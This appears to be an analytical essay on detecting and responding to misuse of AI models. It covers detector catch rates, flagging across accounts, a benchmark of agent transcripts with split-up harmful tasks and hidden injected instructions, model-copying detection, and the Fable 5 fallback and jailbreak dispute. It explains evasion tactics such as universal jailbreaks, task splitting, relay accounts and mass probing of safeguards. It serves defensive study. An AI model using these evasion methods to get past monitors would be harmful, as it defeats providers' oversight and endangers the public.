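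An outside supplier can change the detector unexpectedly. Yang requested one version of Claude as a judge and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field recording which model had answered. A company that didn't log this field could set its thresholds using one detector and then run another without knowing it.

A good detector could also become an excuse for neglecting the model's own training. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the classifier mainly determines how robust the whole system is, and Redwood Research says that refusal training isn't very important to its plan. Both may be right, but a company under commercial pressure could easily take this as permission to do less of it. If refusal training missed 30% of attempts instead of 10%, the joint miss rate in the earlier example would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, even with independent errors.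 If a fault switched off the detector, or someone stole the weights, refusal training would be the only defence left.

### When customers train the model themselves

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Achintalwar and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning compromises a model's built-in safety mechanisms, and they see this as a reason to develop detectors that don't depend on the model. The customer's fine-tuning doesn't change a separate text classifier.

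However, fine-tuning can also give the model knowledge the detector lacks, as Redwood Research points out. Suppose a drug company fine-tunes a model on years of unpublished research. The model can now discuss compounds that aren't in the detector's training data, and the detector may be unable to distinguish a dangerous answer from a routine one. A probe may also become less accurate, because fine-tuning can change the activations it reads.

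The provider could use a prompted copy of the fine-tuned model as the detector, so that both have the same knowledge. But the copy would also inherit any damage to the model's judgement, including damage the customer caused on purpose. Fine-tuning a separate detector on the customer's data would avoid some of this damage, but the provider would have to maintain another detector for each customer. Redwood Research suggests offering fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts. The provider would then know who its customers are and have fewer of them to watch, though the detector would still lack the fine-tuned model's knowledge.

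### One model with good judgement, or several layers

In contrast to the fraud detection approach, Ball and colleagues argue that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so safety has to come from inside the general-purpose model. They prove that a filter much weaker than the model can miss harmful requests. But if the filter is as capable as the model, the provider has to make the filter safe too, and might as well use it in place of the model.

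Ball and colleagues also prove that a more powerful filter isn't always a solution. In some constructed cases, even a filter that runs for longer than the model can't distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, because identifying the harm would take an impractical amount of computation. They suggest that in some situations the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out.

There are also practical arguments for this view. A general-purpose model with good judgement understands the request as well as it understands the task, can see the whole conversation, and doesn't need a separate detector that must be kept up to date with it. OpenAI now trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies so that they can reason about what is safe, and says this works significantly better than its earlier methods.

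But a provider can do both, as OpenAI does by running separate classifiers alongside the models it trains this way. The fraud detection approach doesn't need a perfect filter. The proofs also concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't directly cover probes.

A filter as capable as the model can still be useful, because models often answer requests that they would label harmful if asked. A filter that only produces a score is also less dangerous when it fails, because a customer who fools it gets harmful output only if the model also answers.

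If the model's own judgement is the only defence, one successful jailbreak gets the customer an answer and leaves no flag for anyone to investigate. Anthropic therefore uses Claude's self-assessments alongside its other detectors. According to Zhang and colleagues, the assessments have also helped improve those detectors.

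## Finding misuse across many requests and accounts

The third premise of the fraud detection approach, that a weak detector is enough when serious misuse takes many requests, comes from Ryan Greenblatt, the main author of Redwood Research's plan. Let *c* be the catch rate for one harmful request and *n* the number of harmful requests a plot takes. If each request carries its own independent chance of detection, then

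chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

With Greenblatt's figures, a 5% catch rate per request and a plot that takes 100 requests, the chance of catching at least one request is 99.4% if catches are independent. On average, the first catch would come at the twentieth request.

### Weapons help and cybercrime

Greenblatt paired the 5% detection rate with a false positive rate of 0.1% because he supposed that experts could read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a separate biology service. Nearly all of those requests would be innocent, so the false positive rate would also be about 0.1%. The detector would then have to place 5% of a competent plotter's requests in that top 0.1%.

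If each plotter has a 0.6% chance of evading detection, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is about 70%. Greenblatt suggests that the provider shut down the biology service or make detection much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build a bioweapon with the model. On his figures, the provider catches about 168 plotters for each one who succeeds, so it should learn of the problem early. If the plotters came one after another, it would have about a 98% chance of catching all of the first four. If many started in the same week, some could finish before anyone opened an investigation.

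Cybercrime is different because thousands of people already hack for a living. Unless a model is far better than they are, it adds to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Greenblatt guesses that a provider could keep the damage under $100 million by limiting harmful requests to fewer than 100,000, or $1,000 a request. A few hundred harmful answers might be intolerable for bioweapons but would hardly matter for cybercrime, so the detector can be less reliable.

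Monitoring for hacking also has to be cheaper, because a provider can't move hacking knowledge into a separate service as easily as virology and so has to monitor its main API. Greenblatt would use a cascade, in which a cheap check decides what goes to a more expensive one, and would also run the more expensive check on a random sample. People would read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. If the estimated damage still grew too large, the provider could start requiring identity checks.

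Recent attacks suggest that hacking can now cause harm much faster than this picture implies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents make many requests in that time, so the detector still has many chances to flag the attack, but a reviewer who reads the flags the next morning may be too late to stop it.

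### What the 99.4% depends on

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as Greenblatt had them.

| Change | Chance of stopping the plot |
|---|---|
| None | 99.4% |
| The plot takes 30 requests | 79% |
| The plot takes 10 requests | 40% |
| The detector catches 1% of harmful requests | 63% |
| Reviewers recognise only half of the misuse they are shown | 92% |
| The detector never catches a fifth of plotters | 80% |
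| A ban keeps out only one plotter in ten | 39% |

Of his assumptions, Greenblatt is least sure about the number of requests, and he says he is not a biosecurity expert. In a footnote, he considers the possibility that a model occasionally gives answers so good that between 1 and 30 requests would be dangerous. He doubts this would help a plotter much but calls it a possible crux.

Two cases from Anthropic differ in how long the work took. One researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Another customer produced a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, with experimental design and statistical plans, in about an hour. Neither was a known weapons project, and the bird flu researcher was using much weaker models. But the second case suggests that a capable model can do a lot of expert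 work in one session. A reader of Greenblatt's post made a similar point, that someone might need only a handful of answers from a model that surpasses human experts. Greenblatt agreed, but thought AI might already have transformed the world by then.

The formula also assumes that each request has an independent 5% chance of being caught. Suppose the detector never catches a fifth of plotters, perhaps because they write in a language in which it works poorly or have found a reliable way past it. If it catches 6.25% of everyone else's harmful requests, its average catch rate is still 5%, but the chance of stopping a plot cannot exceed 80%, however many requests the plot takes. A test that counts only individual requests would give the same 5% in both situations.

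Greenblatt's proposed test avoids this problem because it measures how often people are caught. A red team of biology and language model experts would try to make about 50 varied harmful requests while keeping their chance of getting caught low, and the provider would repeat this with several teams. The teams would know the detection system's general design but not necessarily its secret details. If each request had an independent 5% chance of being caught, the provider should catch about 92% of such teams. If one team got through every time while the others failed, it would have found a blind spot. Applying a random selection of detectors to each request, as Greenblatt suggests, would also help, since an attacker who could fool one detector would keep meeting others.

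Finally, a flag has to end the plot. A reviewer must recognise the misuse, and the ban must keep the person out. If *h* is the share of correctly flagged misuse that reviewers recognise and *r* is the chance that a ban holds, each request has a chance of *c* × *h* × *r* of stopping the plot:

chance of stopping the plot = 1 − (1 − *chr*)^*n*

If reviewers recognise half of the misuse and half of the bans hold, the chance of stopping the plot falls from 99.4% to 72%. If a banned person can always come back unrecognised, *r* is zero and so is that chance. The provider would ban the plotter about five times over 100 requests without preventing anything. Review also takes time, so Greenblatt suggests pausing access for customers who have many requests awaiting review.

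### Flags on innocent customers

Innocent customers who make many requests are likely to be flagged eventually. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per request, an innocent customer who makes 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one flag, and one who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance. A provider that closed accounts after one flag would soon lose most of its regular customers. Instead, it can have someone review single flags or wait until an account has accumulated several.

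| Flags needed | Innocent customers affected, 100 requests | Innocent customers affected, 1,000 requests | Plotters caught, 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 0.46% | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 8% | 88% |

Waiting for a third flag cuts the number of affected innocent light users by a factor of more than 600 and still catches most plotters. It doesn't protect heavy users nearly as well, so the provider has to consider how many requests a customer makes. This helps a plotter who makes 900 ordinary requests along with 100 harmful ones, because they look more like a heavy user. If the provider waited for five flags in 1,000 requests, it would affect about 0.4% of innocent customers but catch only 71% of such plotters.

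A better method is to update the probability that the customer is a plotter after every request. A plotter's harmful request is 50 times as likely to set off a flag as an innocent one (5% against 0.1%), so each flag multiplies the odds by 50. Each request without a flag multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.951. Suppose one customer in a million is a plotter and plotters make only harmful requests. Five flags in 100 requests would raise the probability from one in a million to about 72%. Three would raise it only to about one in a thousand. A single flag would lower it, because a plotter would set off about five on average in 100 requests.

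These calculations treat false flags as independent, but they often aren't, because the same customer tends to ask the same kind of question. Google's probe flagged 6.7% of innocent security questions that resemble attacks, so a professional tester who asked 100 of them would collect six or seven flags. Greenblatt's plotter would collect five. Ranking customers by number of flags would therefore put the tester above the plotter. The provider also has to look at what the flagged requests were for and whether together they serve a harmful project.

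### O'Gara's case for stronger detectors

Greenblatt's plan began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), which argued that more people should work on making AI systems hard to fool. O'Gara pointed out that a decade of research and thousands of papers had produced few lasting defences. On a simple test of sorting images into ten categories, the best systems still failed on three inputs in ten, even when the attacker could make only limited changes. Another study used new attacks to defeat ten published methods for detecting inputs designed to fool a model.

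After Greenblatt set out his plan in the comments, O'Gara replied that it still relied on automated detectors, so weak ones would make it more expensive or less effective. He estimated the cost of having people check every request instead. If a ChatGPT subscriber makes 300 requests a month and each takes 15 seconds to check, the work takes 75 minutes and costs $18.75 at $15 an hour, nearly all of the $20 subscription. A detector that could safely exclude 99% of requests from review would cut that cost by 99%, but attackers often got past detectors in half or more of their attempts.

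Greenblatt answered that those attackers had probably been free to keep trying, whereas a customer who is banned the first time they are caught can't practise. O'Gara accepted that bans would help a lot, though nobody had publicly tested them. He also thought Claude 2, a model of the time, would probably meet the standard of 5% and 0.1%. He still worried that defence might get harder, especially once models accepted images, and that attacks might then regularly succeed more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt thought a detector could often ignore the image and judge the text of the reply.

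Both men agreed that better detectors would make the plan cheaper, and disagreed mainly about whether the plan could work without them. O'Gara's concern matters most for plotters whom a detector never catches. A universal jailbreak, like the one experts later found for one version of Anthropic's classifiers, may protect a plotter equally on every request.

Greenblatt's assumption that customers can't practise also looks doubtful for a well-funded opponent. According to Anthropic, one AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A lone plotter with one verified account would find this much harder.

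### What counts as an account

The formulas use the number of requests per person, but a provider counts requests per account. All the users of a customer's app share one key, a secret string that the app sends with each request to identify the customer.

Suppose an app has 10,000 users who each make 100 requests a month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the provider should expect about 1,000 false flags a month on the app's account. One plotter among the users would add about five flags, which the provider would never notice because the monthly total varies by around 30 by chance. If every request carried a code for the end user, the provider could look for users with three or more flags. It would find one or two innocent users and have an 88% chance of finding the plotter. An identifier such as the one OpenAI recommends can therefore make the search practical without any change to the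 detector.

The provider has to trust the customer to supply those codes, and a customer who secretly resells access has a strong incentive not to. The smallpox-family grant application came from one of these accounts, which Anthropic found was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A flag on such an account may be weak evidence about most of the people using it.

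Someone other than the owner may also be using an account. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen API keys, which mixed the hacker's requests with those of the legitimate owners.

Providers therefore try to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic traced the relay's logins to infrastructure that a banned group of accounts had also used. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that outside security companies had already reported. The email address used to register one of the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

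Linking accounts strengthens the repeated-request argument because it combines flags that would look minor on separate accounts and makes a ban harder to evade. An identity check does both more directly. In Greenblatt's plan, the provider also considers links to banned people when it checks new applicants. The detector could use the applicant's background and stated reason for wanting access. For example, a request about growing a virus is less suspicious when it comes from a known vaccine laboratory, though using this information reduces that customer's privacy somewhat.

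Anthropic can ask for identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Most customers never have to show identification, but the check depends on something else raising suspicion first. Criminals can also get past identity checks, and Anthropic describes a group that had automated doing so at other online services. The checks still make new accounts harder to open. If 5% of harmful requests are caught and each catch ends an account, a criminal who needs 100,000 such requests would go through about 5,000 accounts, which is much harder when each needs a convincing identity and not just an email address.

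### Harm spread over many exchanges

A customer, or an agent working for one, can reach a harmful goal through requests that each look too ordinary to flag. The detector then needs to read the whole conversation.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests misuse detectors on about 6,200 purpose-built transcripts of an AI agent working for a user. In some, the user has split a harmful task into innocuous-looking parts. In others, the user is honest, but an outsider has hidden a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The set also includes harmless tasks and versions in which the agent refuses.

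Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early to justify stopping the agent, and one at message 71 would be too late.

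Pramod and colleagues ran 17 detectors, most of them general-purpose models with different instructions. One detector read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's actions. Given a random harmful transcript and a random harmless one, it would score the harmful one higher about 95% of the time for split-up tasks and 99% for hidden instructions. A detector that judged everything in the conversation did equally well on split-up tasks but got only 52% on hidden instructions, which is close to chance.

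Detectors did much worse when they also had to flag the harm at the right time. The table shows four detectors' results on split-up tasks, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the detector judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, with no context | 78% | 33% |
| Everything, with the conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
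| The agent's actions, with the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations picked out by another step | 93% | 50% |

Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each column separately, so a detector might not achieve both figures with a single threshold. The timing figures are also optimistic, since choosing thresholds on separate data lowered them by about 12 percentage points on average.

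Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag that stops an agent may interrupt legitimate work, but one that the provider only adds to the account's record is a useful warning if the task does turn out to be harmful. Most detectors also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the harm became apparent. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong, but a fraud team would often want to know that the customer had requested something harmful.

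The most encouraging result for this approach is the rise from 78% to 94% or more when the detector could read earlier messages. But the 10% limit on false flags is 100 times the rate in Greenblatt's example, and a single model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the results of their actions. Pramod and colleagues also say that good performance on the benchmark doesn't show how well a detector would work against someone trying to evade it.

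### Detecting attempts to copy a model

Copying a model gives a provider more chances to notice than any other kind of misuse, because the copier needs a great many replies. Each request may be a legitimate question about medicine or programming, so it is the overall pattern of requests that reveals the copying.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, describe a detector that doesn't try to judge individual requests. It takes a window of 1,500 requests and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the window with batches of past traffic that the provider trusts, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

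MMD² = average similarity within the trusted batch + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets of requests come from the same kind of traffic, requests are about as similar across the sets as within each, so the result is close to zero. It rises as the new window differs more. To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues compared many pairs of trusted batches and chose a value that only 5% of the comparisons exceeded. The detector therefore needs no examples of copying, which suits a provider with few confirmed cases.

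Across 14 pairings of copying methods with ordinary traffic, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows and caught every window in which a copier made a quarter, half or all of the requests. It caught 94% of windows when the copier's share was 10%, and 59% when the share was 5%. In a separate test on five pairings, increasing the window size from 100 to 1,500 requests raised the catch rate at a 5% share from 1.2% to 74%.

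The detector depends on clean reference traffic. When copiers' requests made up 5% of the reference traffic, it flagged 63% of innocent windows and almost none of the windows in which the copier had a 5% share. A slow, unnoticed copier could therefore corrupt the reference. Liu and colleagues also tested copiers who chose more ordinary-looking requests. In the one setting they tried, this lowered the catch rate at a 5% copier share from 84% to as little as 70%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

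Detection would probably be harder on real API traffic. In most of the tests, the ordinary requests came from a single task, such as classifying film reviews, so the copier's questions stood out more than they would among everything people ask a general-purpose model. An innocent company that launched a new kind of app might also look unusual. At 100 million requests a day, a 0.3% false positive rate would mean about 200 false alarms daily, each covering a window of 1,500 requests. Reviewers could manage that many if they could tell quickly what each one was about.

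The campaigns that Anthropic reports are far larger than these windows. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. At that rate, each account would fill a window of 1,500 requests in two days. If the provider handled 100 million exchanges a day and mixed all its customers together in the same windows, the campaign would make up only 3% of the traffic, less than the smallest share that Liu and colleagues tested. It is therefore better to build windows from one account, or from a group of accounts that seem to belong together.

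Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used in the Alibaba campaign, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. The company now tries to identify the organisation behind a network and act against all its accounts together.

### What providers say they caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case began in May 2026, when its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and escapes immunity. Such work can help vaccine development, but the application named a military research institute. Anthropic investigated because of that combination, even though the classifier had already blocked the exchanges.

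The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. They banned the associated accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator was back within days. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. The case supports the idea that one flag can expose a much larger operation, but it also shows that a ban alone may achieve little.

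In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 fake profiles talking with at least 25,000 real people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. A detector that read each exchange separately would therefore have found little, even across more than 2 million messages. Most of the Claude accounts involved belonged to reseller networks, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its broader checks for account abuse.

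A third operation used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses for customers in Russia. Anthropic calls the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches "individually mundane". But the buyer also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. A detector that scored only the purchasing requests could have missed the briefings that revealed their purpose.

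OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a group of accounts used ChatGPT to write social media posts for invented people and to automate posting them. The operators also asked it to polish their work reports, which revealed how they were trying to keep the operation secret. People who use a model for everything may reveal their plans to the provider as well as their individual tasks, though a careful offender wouldn't.

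A provider sees only the part of an operation that uses its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models at different stages. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. If a plotter splits 100 requests equally among four providers, and each provider's detector has a 5% chance of catching each request, any one provider has only a 72% chance of catching the plotter. The combined chance is still 99.4%, but only if the provider that catches the plotter tells the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they share some findings.

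### Why a list of catches gives no catch rate

A provider's catch rate can't be calculated from its threat reports alone, because they list only the misuse it caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It missed about 92 accounts if those were 90% of all such accounts, but nearly 16,000 if they were 5%.

Anthropic banned more accounts during the year than these 832, which it chose because it had enough detail about them. The September report is even more selective, because Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel and says that they "aren't typical misuse". A longer list next year could result from more misuse, better detectors, more customers or a larger team of investigators.

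The missed cases probably also differ from the caught ones. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests are often a sign of an unsophisticated offender, because a skilled one can make each exchange look beneficial. The caught cases will therefore tend to include too many careless offenders, and a provider that trained its next detector mainly on those cases would get better at catching careless offenders.

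Providers could roughly estimate their catch rate by comparing the results of two ways of finding misuse. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through both automated safeguards and human investigations. Suppose the safeguards had found 600 offenders and investigators, working independently, had found 300, with 150 on both lists. The safeguards would have caught half of the investigators' cases, which suggests a catch rate of about 50% and roughly 1,200 offenders in all. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. But if investigators start from the safeguards' flags, the overlap will be too large and the estimated catch rate too high. The estimate would also leave out offenders whom neither method could find.

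Greenblatt's red teams offer a more direct measure, because the provider knows how many teams took part and can count the ones it missed. If it caught 45 of 50 teams working secretly on the live service, it could report a catch rate of 90% for opponents of that skill. The accuracy of that figure would still depend on how well the teams imitated real misusers.

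## Acting on a flag: blocks, weaker models and the case of Claude Fable 5

The fourth premise of the fraud detection approach is that the provider can act in time after a detector flags an exchange. Because the provider can't take back an answer, it has to act on many flags before the customer sees a reply, which leaves no time for a person to review them. Responses to these flags have to be automatic, and they have to be mild because most of the customers they affect will be innocent.

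### What a provider can do

| Response | Speed | Can the provider undo it? | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Immediate | Yes, by answering later | No answer |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Immediate | Yes, by rerunning the request | A poorer answer |
| Hold or slow the replies | Immediate | Yes, by releasing them | A wait, which adds up for agents |
| Send the exchange to a reviewer | Minutes to days | Little to undo | Some privacy, and perhaps a wait |
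| Suspend the account | Immediate once someone decides | Partly, because lost working time stays lost | All work stops |
| Ban the customer | Immediate once someone decides | Only if the customer appeals and wins | Loss of the service and of any product built on it |
| Give verified professionals looser limits | Days or weeks, before any request | Partly, because answers already given stay given | An application and proof of identity |

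Under the rule for setting thresholds, each response to a flag has its own threshold. If a miss does 10,000 units of harm and a needless refusal does 1, the threshold for refusing is about 0.01%, as before. If a needless ban does 1,000 units of harm, the threshold for a ban is about 9%. That figure should be somewhat lower because a ban also prevents the customer's later requests. Even so, a provider would need far more evidence to close an account than to refuse one request.

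Evidence takes time to collect, and some attacks are over within hours, so providers respond in two stages. Software immediately refuses the request or sends it to a weaker model, and people decide later what to do about the account.

### One model under two names

The best-documented case of fallback is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic held back a general release until it had better safeguards.

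On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra detectors. Both cost the same per token.

Anthropic's launch post lists three subjects for these detectors: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. The system card adds a fourth, a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. When a detector flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the customer saw a notice. The API blocked flagged requests and gave a reason, unless the customer had set up a fallback. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model then because it had more confidence in its guardrails.

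The system card reports that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, as expected if Opus 4.8 was answering most of the questions. In a mode that blocked flagged requests without falling back to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 made no progress on such tests. Nobody was trying to evade the detectors in those runs. In separate attempts to get past them, an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

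The older model also has to be weak in the subject that set off the flag. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The likely reason is that Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity detector and also falls back to Opus 4.8, as described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The still newer Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use biology. As the weaker models improve, some of them need the same protection as the strongest one, and the provider has to keep an older model running to take their flagged requests.

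### The safety margin

A detector makes mistakes near its threshold, so Anthropic sets the threshold low enough to block many requests that it believes are harmless. It calls these deliberately blocked requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

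In a companion post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders, as ransomware does.
- **High-risk dual use** is everyday work for security professionals but looks like an attack. An example is penetration testing, in which a company has someone try to break into its own systems.
- **Low-risk dual use** mostly helps defenders, and includes finding flaws that other available models can already find.
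- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic wants Fable 5's detectors to block everything in the first two groups. It would prefer to allow the third, but the detectors block a large fraction of it as part of the margin, along with some requests in the fourth. The request to list the weaknesses in some server code could fall into the second group or the third, depending on how hard the weaknesses are to find, and that may be unclear until the model has analyzed the code.

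The cost rule explains why a provider would do this: when a miss is far worse than a false flag, nearly every request just above the best threshold is harmless. Fallback lowers the threshold further, because an innocent customer who gets a slightly poorer answer loses less than one who gets nothing. On the other hand, the weaker model may give a real attacker some help. Let C_weak be the harm that this help does. Falling back is then cheaper than letting the stronger model answer when

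*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss − C_weak)

If the same miss does 10,000 units of harm and an unnecessary refusal does 1, the threshold for refusing is a 1 in 10,001 chance of misuse. If an unnecessary fallback does only 0.1 units of harm, and misuse of the weaker model still does a fifth of the original harm, or 2,000 units, the threshold falls to about 1 in 80,000. The provider can then justify flagging requests that are only an eighth as likely to be misuse, even though a fallback prevents less harm than a refusal. These figures are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published its own, so nobody outside the company can check whether its margin is the right size.

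The margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful to attackers. Many jailbreaks unblock one narrow kind of behaviour, and some get an attacker only as far as the margin, where the answers are probably harmless anyway. A wider margin helps little against a universal jailbreak.

### Who runs into the blocks

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. A session can contain many requests, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 0.05% figure for Anthropic's next-generation Constitutional Classifiers. That figure is a share of exchanges, and it comes from a weapons detector running on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

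Much of the difference between the 0.05% and 5% figures comes from counting requests in one and sessions in the other. If a detector flagged 0.05% of requests at random, about 5% of sessions with 100 requests each would contain a flag. But the figures also come from different models, subjects and thresholds, so they can't be converted into each other. Both include any real misuse that the detectors caught, so neither is a false positive rate.

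An average of 5% also doesn't show how unevenly flags are spread across customers. If one session in 25 belonged to a biologist or chemist and all of those sessions fell back, the overall rate would be 4%, even though no other customer saw a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar problem for independent organisations that test models. They couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

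Fable's detectors check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a customer can set one off with text that somebody else wrote. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the rest of the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the customer switches back. Switching back may cause another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that its detectors block before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. This makes it more expensive to send thousands of trial requests and see which get through. The charge applies to the detectors for biology, model copying and frontier AI development, where Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest. It doesn't apply to cybersecurity, presumably because too many innocent customers would be charged.

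### Withdrawal and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A provider that knows little about its customers may have to choose between doing nothing and cutting them all off.

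In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, many of whom had complained that the safeguards were too broad. After two weeks of testing with the government and Amazon, it reported that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

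Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others shared it. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that a broad group of cybersecurity experts had criticised the government's action. One of them, Alex Stamos of Stanford University, said that almost nobody in the industry thought the action had any factual basis.

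Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity detector that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. Anthropic admitted that the detector also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

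The blogger thezvi had predicted a problem of this kind in *AI #173*, while the model was offline. Thezvi argued that Anthropic could close the gap only by removing much of Fable 5's ability to program, because writing secure code and finding insecure code take much the same skill. The outcome was milder, since Fable 5 remained a coding model. But the extra false flags affected ordinary programmers, most of whom had never asked for help with security.

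The dispute also showed that the company and the government had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find.

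The first of these scores can decide the outcome by itself. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. In the cost rule, C_miss depends on what else the attacker could use, and it falls as other tools become able to do the same thing. A provider that never revises its threshold will therefore keep blocking requests after blocking them has stopped being useful.

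### The August biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including everyday questions about health. It worried that well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and that the model had become capable enough to give it.

One exercise in the system card illustrates the second worry. Six teams, each with a PhD biologist and a language model expert, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such a specialist outperformed every team with one. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model could make up for expertise that an attacker may lack.

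Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a crude detector and refined it afterwards. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise detector would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who had no questions about biology.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the detector's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the detector. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Customers could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

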